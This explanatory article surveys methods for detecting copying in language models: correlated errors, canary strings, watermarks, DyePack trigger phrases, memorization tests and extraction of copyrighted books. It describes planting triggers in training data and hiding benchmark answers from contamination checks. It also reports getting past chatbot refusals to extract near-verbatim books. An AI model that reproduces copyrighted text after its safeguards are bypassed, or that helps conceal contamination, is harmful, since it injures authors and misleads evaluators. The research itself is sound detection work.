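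The same work measures false positives on Colombian school exams from 2009, using 100,000 pairs of students who sat each exam in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. The nominal rate was 1 pair per 1,000. Across 12 exams, the best version of omega flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 pairs per 1,000. A version that replaced the normal approximation with an exact calculation flagged between 1.28 and 1.61.

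These rates are very low, and few methods for detecting copying have had such a large test. However, classmates may have learned the same mistake from their teacher, so innocent pairs in one room could match more often than pairs in different rooms.

The index also does worse with weak students. In Sunbul and Yormaz's simulations, the false-positive rate reached 11% when both students had below-average ability, although it mostly stayed near or below the nominal rate. They simulated only 100 pairs for each combination of abilities, so the 11% is rough.

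They also simulated students who copied a quarter of an 80-question exam. The index detected nearly all the copying on difficult questions in most conditions, but it detected none for some combinations of able students and easy questions. An able student who copies the answer to an easy question would probably have given the same answer anyway.

Vista, in *Implementation of the Omega (ω) Index to Detect Large-Scale Systematic Cheating*, applied the index to whole groups in a simulation based on the answers of 64,232 pupils. The index flagged 16 of 18 simulated cheating groups and no honest groups.

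Seating plans provide another baseline. After two students reported cheating on a science midterm at a top American university, the professor asked two economists to look for it, according to NBER's *How to Catch Cheating Students?* Their paper, *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015), found strong evidence that at least 10% of the students had cheated. Matching wrong answers were a stronger sign of cheating than matching right answers.

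When the university assigned seats at random and increased monitoring, the cheating virtually disappeared. But friends who revise together may also choose to sit together, and random seating would separate them too, so the case for copying also depends on what Levitt and Lin report, that studying together can't explain their findings. Glogowsky and Rincke also used students who did not sit together as controls, and estimated that at least 7.7% of pairs sitting side by side had copied.

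### Language models often make the same mistakes

Language models also take multiple-choice exams, and thousands of their answers are public. Separately built models often choose the same wrong option, so a few shared errors are weak evidence that one trained on another's outputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For every pair of models, it counts how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

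| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

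If models picked among three wrong options at random, ten shared errors would be about 59,000 times as likely with copying as without it, assuming that a copy reproduces every error and that the questions are independent. If models that are both wrong instead give the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, the ratio is about 165. Even that is too high if one misconception caused several of the errors.

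Later work shows the same pattern in newer models and other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models grading the same items were all wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters.

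Choosing models from different families doesn't reduce shared errors much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families.

Some shared mistakes have an obvious cause. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* includes a question about the smallest human chromosome. The answer is chromosome 21, but every model that got it wrong chose 22. Human chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest, so 22 is the natural wrong answer for anyone who knows the convention.

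The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question where the key gives B but all four models tested answered D. If D is correct, the models share a right answer, which is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake would be.

A better baseline is therefore how often other models make the same mistake on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates this from all the models outside the pair being compared. If twenty models choose chromosome 22, a match between two of them is almost no evidence of copying, but a match on chromosome 9 is worth investigating if only those two models in the collection choose it.

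Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers unusually often, even against a high baseline. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, as expected, since one was built on a close relative of the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the benchmark, or roughly 3,000 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between these two models. Coincidence can't plausibly explain agreement that high, but we can't tell from the figure whether one model was trained on the other, both came from a third, or the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice.

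Models also converge on questions that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 responses per prompt from each. They compared embeddings of the responses and found that different models' responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, where 1 means identical. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

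Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, which mostly answer different prompts. They acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) used a more demanding comparison, with pairs of responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold that the earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first looked.

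Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply have learned a common human habit. Nobody has yet measured how often people today would say "river" if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

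### Markers with a known chance of matching

The baselines above are all estimates. Someone who plants a randomly chosen marker can instead calculate how often a model that never saw it would match it by chance.

The simplest marker is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in a test's files. A model has about one chance in 10^38 of guessing a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that produces the string has almost certainly trained on text containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a canary string so that developers can find its files and leave them out of training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a developer who wants a higher score can train on the files anyway. The developer can also delete the string and keep the questions.

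A copyright trap is a made-up passage that an author hides in a book or web page. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted traps into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They chose that size because such models don't naturally memorize much, which makes it difficult to test whether a text was in the training data (membership inference). They could detect only long traps that they had repeated many times. For these, the test scored a trap from the training data higher than an unused one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this reliable, but the result from any single trap is weak evidence.

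Watermarking spreads the marker through the wording of the whole test. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and a program rewrites the questions to favour green tokens. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes how to look for traces afterwards by feeding the questions to a suspect model and counting its green next-token predictions. If half the vocabulary is green, a model that never saw the rewritten questions should make about 500 green predictions out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 564 would be four standard deviations above the expected count, like the omega score of 4.0.

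These traces can be faint. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) compares counting green predictions with its own method, which also uses watermarked rephrasings, on two benchmarks that a model had seen four times in training. Counting green predictions gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the model hadn't trained on the benchmark. It therefore detected neither benchmark, while the paper's own method detected both.

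### Test questions with random wrong answers

In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant wrong answers in a test. They add an odd phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to a group of test questions and list the same randomly chosen option as the answer to every question in the group. Each group has its own phrase and its own random option. A model that trains on the test learns to give the planted option when it sees the phrase.

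The check takes a model's most common answer for each group of questions and counts how many of those answers match the planted option. Each group counts once, however many questions it contains, because a model that always answers A when unsure could otherwise score many matches from that one habit.

With ten options, an untrained model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each marker, whatever its habits, because the options were random. The probability of matching at least six of eight is

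28 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^2 + 8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8 ≈ 0.000023

or about 2 in 100,000. The 28 is the number of ways to choose which six markers match, and the 8 is the number of ways to choose which seven do.

Cheng and colleagues tested five models before and after training them on marked tests. Before training, no model matched more than one marker. After training on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, four models matched all eight markers and the fifth matched seven. On Big-Bench-Hard, which has seven options per question, all five trained models matched all eight markers.

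For tasks with free-form answers, the markers were opening phrases such as "Ah, an interesting one!" Four of the trained models again matched all eight, but Llama 2 matched only four, so a cut-off of six would have missed it. The chance of matching at least four is about 0.5% under the formula, although the paper gives 5.02%.

In these main experiments, the models trained only on the marked test. A benchmark in a huge web crawl would probably leave a weaker trace, and the method worked less well with smaller tests. The random choice of options guarantees the false-positive rate, but nothing guarantees the detection rate.

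### What survives cleaning

Before training, developers often remove duplicates and low-quality text, and some rewrite what is left. These steps affect each kind of marker differently. Most of the table's entries are inferences from how the markers work, because researchers have tested only parts of it.

| Marker | Paraphrase | Filtering | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Reworded questions usually lose it | Easy to find; deleting only the string leaves the questions unmarked | One copy may survive, but with fewer repetitions to memorize |
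| Copyright trap | Changes the passage that the test looks for | A developer who looks for traps can remove them | Removes the exact repetitions that detection needs |
| Watermarked wording | Weakens or erases the pattern of green tokens | Hard to filter, because nothing looks out of place | Reduces repetition, so the trace is fainter |
| Random wrong answers | May drop the phrase or correct the answer | Checking the answers could expose them | Little effect, because the questions differ |

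Deduplication is a particular problem for copyright traps because they depend on repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose wording varies slightly between copies so that exact deduplication won't remove them. It argues that ordinary quality filters should also keep them because traps resemble human writing, but leaves a full test to future work.

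If markers are lost, a model that trained on the test can look as if it didn't. For example, if a developer paraphrases every question and corrects the planted answers, the model can still learn the real answers without matching any marker.

A marker also has to be added to a benchmark before the model trains on it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help with benchmarks already released without a marker. Those benchmarks need other tests for copying.

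Even a perfect match on all eight markers doesn't show which of a model's correct answers came from memory. Llama 2 got 16.1% of one set of MMLU-Pro questions right before Cheng and colleagues trained it on them, and 47.5% afterwards. It still missed more than half after seeing every answer, and it could already answer some of the questions it got right before the training.

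## Experiments on models whose training data are known

Llama 2's scores before and after it trained on the marked questions show how training on a whole test affected the model. In principle, a similar comparison can show whether a model memorized one particular text. Researchers would train one model with the text and another without it, then measure how much better the first predicts the text. Training twice is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to get a similar answer from a single model.

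### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, call this difference counterfactual memorization. For a text x,

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. If models trained on a recipe get 80% of its tokens right and models not trained on it get 30%, the recipe scores 0.50.

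The formula averages over many models because any two training runs differ by chance. Like Deng and colleagues with songs, Zhang and colleagues left out random subsets rather than one text at a time. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could reuse the same 400 models for every document. The experiment still took 1,200 training runs, with models of about 112 million weights each. Llama 3.1 70B has more than 600 times as many weights, and nobody is likely to repeat the experiment at that size.

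In a collection of news articles, a notice written in capital letters scored 0.65, a recipe for pork soup scored 0.58, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two notices about share options scored less than 0.04 because a website had used the same template for one company after another, so a model could learn the template from the other notices. Some garbled texts also scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them.

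Duplicates cause a more serious problem. Suppose fifty websites post the same limerick. Deleting one copy from the training data leaves forty-nine, so the model predicts the limerick about equally well either way and the score is close to zero, even if the model can recite all of it. To find out whether the model could have produced the limerick without seeing it, a researcher would have to delete all fifty copies. Zhang and colleagues found that texts with more duplicates tended to score lower.

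Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter version. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so that recitation depends less on memory. They therefore count a text as memorized only once the model predicts it better than any model could without training on it. They measure this by the loss, a penalty that falls as the model gives the right text more probability. If the lowest possible loss without training on the text is 2.0, and a model that trains on it reaches 0.5, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75.

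The choice of measure can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorize strings. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. With a fixed cut-off on the loss, the model seemed to memorize the common string first, after six passes through the data, and the rare one last, after twelve. When they instead compared the model's loss on each string with that of a model that had never trained on it, the order reversed. A model can learn most of a common string's patterns from other strings, so a model trained on that string takes longer to outperform one that wasn't.

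### A cheaper measure that needs only one model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by changing the prompt. They take a passage from the training data, split it into an opening and a continuation, and calculate

ratio = P(continuation | its own opening) / average P(continuation | other openings)

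The average is taken over 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. Suppose a model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.02 after its own opening and 0.005 on average after the others. The ratio is only 4, because the phrase is fairly likely anywhere. If a product code also has a probability of 0.02 after its own opening but averages 0.00001 after the others, the ratio is 2,000. A passage counts as memorized if both the probability after its own opening and the ratio exceed chosen cut-offs.

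To check this prior-aware measure against the ideal experiment, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 passages ending in names that ranged from very rare to very common. For each passage, they retrained a small model on the training data without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. With only 50 passages, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.83. Tiwari and colleagues sensibly recommend the prior-aware measure for ranking passages and don't treat it as a replacement for the full experiment.

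They then tried the new test on the training data of two families of models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would have been labelled as memorized based on high probability alone failed the test. The failure rate reached 90% for four-token names, many of them of politicians, celebrities and countries. More surprisingly, about 40% failed in a set of 50-token continuations where each full passage occurs only once in the training data.

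These percentages depend on the cut-off. Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average ratio for sequences that any model can predict easily, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. Random openings are also a rather weak control. "Thursday, Friday, Saturday" is very likely after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" and very unlikely after a random passage. It therefore has a high ratio, even though a model could learn the days of the week from millions of documents. A high ratio shows that the continuation depends on its opening, which could be because the model memorized the two together or because the opening makes the rest obvious.

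### Comparing a text with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues keep the model and the prompting method the same and compare different texts. They start with candidates, which are passages that are or may be in the training data, and collect matched controls that can't be. The controls should come from the same kind of source as the candidates, have the same format and length, and follow the same selection rule. The model's probability of continuing a passage exactly is that passage's score. The p-value for a candidate is

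p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (number of controls + 1)

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

Statisticians call this a conformal test, and it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the candidate is just another unseen passage, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 3% chance of being in the top three. An investigator who claims memorization whenever p is 0.03 or less will be wrong about 3% of unseen passages, or fewer if some scores tie. With 99 controls, p can never be below 0.01, so a stricter test needs more controls.

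This also corrects for prompts that help the model too much, such as a request to repeat a passage, because they raise the controls' scores as well. Some prompts help too much in ways that are harder to notice. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed using a computer search to find an odd string of tokens that makes a model produce a quotation, and counting the quotation as memorized if the string is shorter. When Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B, a 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that it did.

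### Ten tokens against fifty on Wikipedia

In a larger test, Cooper and colleagues used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, which the model had trained on, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate a continuation, always selecting the most probable next token.

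| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor from the controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 |

The model reproduced 91 ten-token endings among the controls, so the floor, calculated with the same formula as the p-value, is (91 + 1) / 5,001, or 1.84%. A ten-token match is only about four times as likely for a training passage as for an unseen one, which makes it weak evidence of copying. Even shorter matches provide almost no evidence. When the model had to produce just one token, it was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

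The 50-token floor comes from a single control passage. Cooper and colleagues examined it and found that it contained text from before the cut-off date. Without that passage, the floor would be about 0.02%, the lowest value that 5,000 controls can establish, and the ratio would be about 37.

Counting exact matches misses memorized passages that may be fairly probable without being the model's first choice. Cooper and colleagues also scored each passage by its probability and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%, which puts the cut-off at the fifth-highest of the 5,000 control scores. The cut-off was 0.95 for ten-token endings, because some unseen endings are very predictable, and about 0.000009 for 50-token endings. After subtracting the 0.1% expected by chance, they could claim memorization for 1.06% of the ten-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token ones. The model reproduces long endings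 less often, but more of the training passages score above the cut-off because unseen long endings score so low.

A few bad controls can change the results substantially. Twelve of the 5,000 contained text from before the cut-off date, and ten of them were at the top of the ranking. At the strictest setting, removing the twelve raised the share of passages that Cooper and colleagues could call memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such contamination makes the test too cautious, whereas controls that are harder to predict than the candidates lower the threshold, so unseen passages can be counted as memorized.

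The same method can separate memorization from larger models' general advantage in predicting text. Cooper and colleagues repeated the 50-token test on three sizes of OLMo 2, setting a new cut-off for each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share they could call memorized was 7.6% for the smallest model, 9.1% for the next and 11.4% for the largest. Tiwari and colleagues also found more memorized sequences in larger models, but these made up a smaller share of the sequences that the models could easily produce. Both results can be true because a larger model memorizes more and also gets better at producing text it hasn't memorized.

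A 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that a little extra training makes language models recite large parts of copyrighted books. It counted every run of five or more matching words, while researchers in this field usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which can supply names and phrases that then count as matches. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the results don't support the study's claims, because the study didn't run the same procedure on books the models hadn't seen. Without that control, nobody can tell how many of the matches are false positives, though the models may still have memorized a lot. Cooper wrote the note after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs asked about the study, so the dispute could affect court cases.

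### Books by the same author

A copyright case usually concerns one book, so researchers have no population of books to sample. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the training ended. They divided both books in each pair into overlapping windows and calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would follow each 50 tokens with exactly the book's next 50. They rounded the highest probability from the later book up to a power of ten and used the result as the cut-off for the earlier book.

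First the researchers had to remove the quotations in the later books, such as the lines from "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because one famous quotation could have pushed the cut-off close to 1. They used an AI model to help trace the high-scoring passages, and a person checked each one before they removed it.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Cut-off | Share of the earlier book above the cut-off | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
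|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | almost none | almost none |

A probability of 10^-21 for a 50-token passage can be evidence of copying, since it is the product of 50 token probabilities and corresponds to about 0.38 per token. The model assigns higher probabilities than this to passages covering two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but to no 50-token passage of Dan Brown's own prose in his later novel.

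This comparison has no false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and each cut-off comes from one book. If the model had seen neither book in a pair, the highest-scoring passage would be about as likely to come from one as from the other. A single window above the cut-off, which is all *Killer Instinct* has, therefore means very little. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation when two-thirds of a novel scores above the cut-off.

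*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but the model's scores for it look like those for a book it was not trained on.

### Memorized, but out of reach

Many of the memorized passages in *The Da Vinci Code* are so improbable that no user would ever see them. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization, with two conditions:

1. The passage scores above the cut-off from the matched controls.
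2. Somebody using a fixed method would obtain it within a realistic number of attempts, with a chance of, say, 95%.

The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing a passage at least once is roughly 3 divided by the passage's probability. To be extractable within 100,000 attempts, a passage therefore needs a probability of at least about 0.00003. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, while the model shows signs of having memorized 68.5%. Allowing up to five token changes raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

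Beam search is an alternative to repeated sampling that keeps several promising continuations at every step and extends them all. With about as much computation as 20 samples, it recovered word for word some passages, totaling 1.8% of the book, that 100,000 random attempts would probably miss. The second condition therefore depends on the extraction method as well as the number of attempts.

The percentage that a user can extract is the relevant one for judging whether the model could replace the novel, while the larger percentage is relevant to whether the model learned the novel's wording at all.

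### What the false-positive guarantee leaves out

The conformal test's guarantee covers only false positives, so the model may still have memorized a passage that scores below the cut-off.

The false-positive rate also applies to one candidate at a time. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about five of 5,000 unseen passages as memorized. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake across all 5,000 to 0.1% would take about five million controls with a Bonferroni correction.

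The 0.1% is also an average over all the sets of controls an investigator might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 controls, the true rate is above 0.1% for 44% of these sets. It is below about 0.18% for 95% of them, so the difference is small with this many controls.

Poor matching is a bigger worry, because no calculation can correct for it. The guarantee covers only passages like the controls, and an investigator can't always find controls like the passage in question. For example, Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and there are no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. An investigator could use other unseen detective stories, but could then claim only that the model predicts Holmes better than unseen detective stories in general, and some of that difference might come from Doyle's style.

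### Completing text that researchers had removed

Liu and colleagues ran a large-scale experiment close to the ideal one. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. For the model they mainly report on, they first deleted only exact copies of about 150,000 passages that it could complete when given the first half. The retrained model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

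They then went further and removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model still completed about 1% of the passages. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, whereas the passages completed under the weaker filters had included famous quotations.

Cooper and colleagues argue that such results do not show that extraction is an unreliable sign of memorization. Near-duplicates remained in the training data after the deletion, and they consider completing a passage after training on a near-duplicate to be a sign of memorization. They also point out that neither this work nor a similar 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen.

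The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues say they found no case of "creative generalization" in their models, and they mainly criticize the practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for exact runs of shared tokens. Percy Liang is an author of both papers.

Cooper and colleagues have the better argument about whether a model copied, because a near-duplicate in the training data gives the model access to nearly all of the wording. The Roman numerals are a separate problem, which matched controls can address because a model will also continue a counting pattern it has never seen.

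Liu and colleagues are right about the narrower question of where a company got its training text. Suppose a newspaper wants to prove that a company trained a model on its website. If forty other sites had reprinted an article, the model could complete it word for word even if the company had removed every page of the newspaper's own site. The completion would be poor evidence of where the company got the article, although it would be good evidence that the model memorized it.

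Liu and colleagues also showed that somebody could exploit the exact-match rule. They took a social media post that was almost certainly too recent for the models to have seen, made 2,000 copies, and replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones. After a little training on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original post word for word. A developer could hide the answers to a benchmark in training data in the same way, and a search for long runs of matching tokens would not find them.

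### Membership inference and the trouble with dates

Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books usually can't inspect the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to determine from the model's behaviour whether a text was in that data. The simplest method is to check whether the model gives the text a high probability, but clichés in the text get a high probability even if the model wasn't trained on it.

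Stronger methods use reference models. In a version that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, an investigator trains many models with the text and many without it, and records each model's score for the text. The investigator then fits a bell curve to each group's scores and calculates how much more probable the suspect model's score is under the curve for models trained with the text than under the other curve. This is the likelihood ratio that forensic scientists use, applied to the same comparison that Zhang and colleagues make.

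The method works only if the reference models resemble the suspect model in everything except whether the text was in their training data, which an outsider can hardly arrange for a commercial model. With 256 reference models, the investigator also can't directly measure a false-positive rate below about 0.4%, and can reach 0.1% only by assuming that the bell curve is accurate in its tail. Cooper and colleagues' test compares many texts under one model, so it needs good controls but no reference models.

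Many evaluations of membership inference also lacked good controls. Liu and colleagues blame flawed evaluations for slow progress in the field. They cite Das and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the existing test collections suffer from distribution shifts, meaning that the members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to whether the model had trained on them.

Differences in date can make members and non-members easy to tell apart. Few developers publish their training data, so a convenient way to find non-members is to collect text written after training ended. Suppose a collection has 100 news articles from 2022 as members and 100 from 2025 as non-members, and 70 of the later articles mention something that happened after 2022. A program that labels those 70 as non-members and everything else as members will be right about 170 of the 200 articles, or 85%, without consulting the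 model.

A method that does use the model can succeed for the same bad reason. The later articles contain new names and events, so the model assigns them a lower probability. The method would also label unseen articles from 2022 as members, because they contain nothing new either. An author or a court needs to know about these false positives, but the collection contains no unseen articles from 2022 that would reveal them.

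The best remedy is for developers to hold back a random sample of documents before training, so that the documents used in training (members) and those left out (non-members) come from the same sources and dates. Outsiders can at least check whether a program given only the texts can tell the two groups apart. If it can, a membership test's success on that collection may have little to do with what the model memorized. The singing indicators that Koutsikos and colleagues removed from their music classifier exposed the same kind of flaw.

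Cooper and colleagues' controls are also newer than their candidates. Wikipedia entries from 2024 probably contain more unfamiliar names than entries from 2021 to 2023, so the true floor for ten-token matches could be somewhat higher than 1.84%. The gaps between the books are much longer, at 22 years for Dan Brown's two novels. *Killer Instinct* came out in 2006 and its control in 2025, yet the model's scores for the two are almost indistinguishable. A gap in dates alone therefore doesn't seem to produce results like those for *The Da Vinci Code*, though one pair of thrillers is a small sample.

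## Copying found in deployed models: books, lyrics and mathematics

Researchers can't retrain a company's released model without a particular book, and they often don't know what the model was trained on. They have to infer copying from the model's output or, if the company has published the weights, from the probabilities the model assigns to the book's text. Books suit this kind of test because they allow matches too long to be coincidental.

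### Books in models that anyone can download

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every ten characters. They calculated the probability that a model given the first half of a window would reproduce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

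A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one passage above a chosen probability. All the models in the table were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
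| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had access to both books, but only the Llama models memorized much of *Harry Potter*, and none memorized much of the other book. Such differences would not show in an average across books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of Orwell's *1984*.

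The researchers also ran the test where memorization of the book was impossible or very unlikely. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could complete passages in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all containing famous quotations that Coates and the model had both drawn from other sources, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Llama 3.1 could complete the copyright notice and popular quotations in *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training ended. No other passage in the novel had a probability above 1 in 10^15.

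The 0.1% cut-off therefore produces very few false positives, but it misses a lot of memorization, including the many passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that only a cut-off based on matched controls detects. Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

High coverage does not by itself mean that a user could obtain the book, because each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text. To produce the whole of *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, continuing from its own output. Their program inserted the chapter headings, since the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The prompt contained almost none of the book, so it can't explain the result's similarity score of 0.992, where 1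 is a perfect match with the real book.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights private and try to stop it from reciting copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the model succeeded, they kept asking it to continue without supplying more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers found a way around their refusals.

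A model reciting a long book makes small slips, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates them without counting chance matches. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, works as follows:

1. Find the runs of words that occur in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if at most ten words separate them, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
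4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the number of words in the book.

The joining steps also require the gaps between blocks to be of similar length in the two texts. If a 10,000-word story yields matching blocks of 5,000, 400 and 60 words, the last is too short to count, so recall is 5,400 / 10,000, or 54%.

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
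|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even 821 words in a row is far too many for coincidence. The models had different settings, so the percentages can't be used to rank them by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 recited most of the first chapter and then refused to continue. Restarting at later chapters and retrying after refusals could extract more text.

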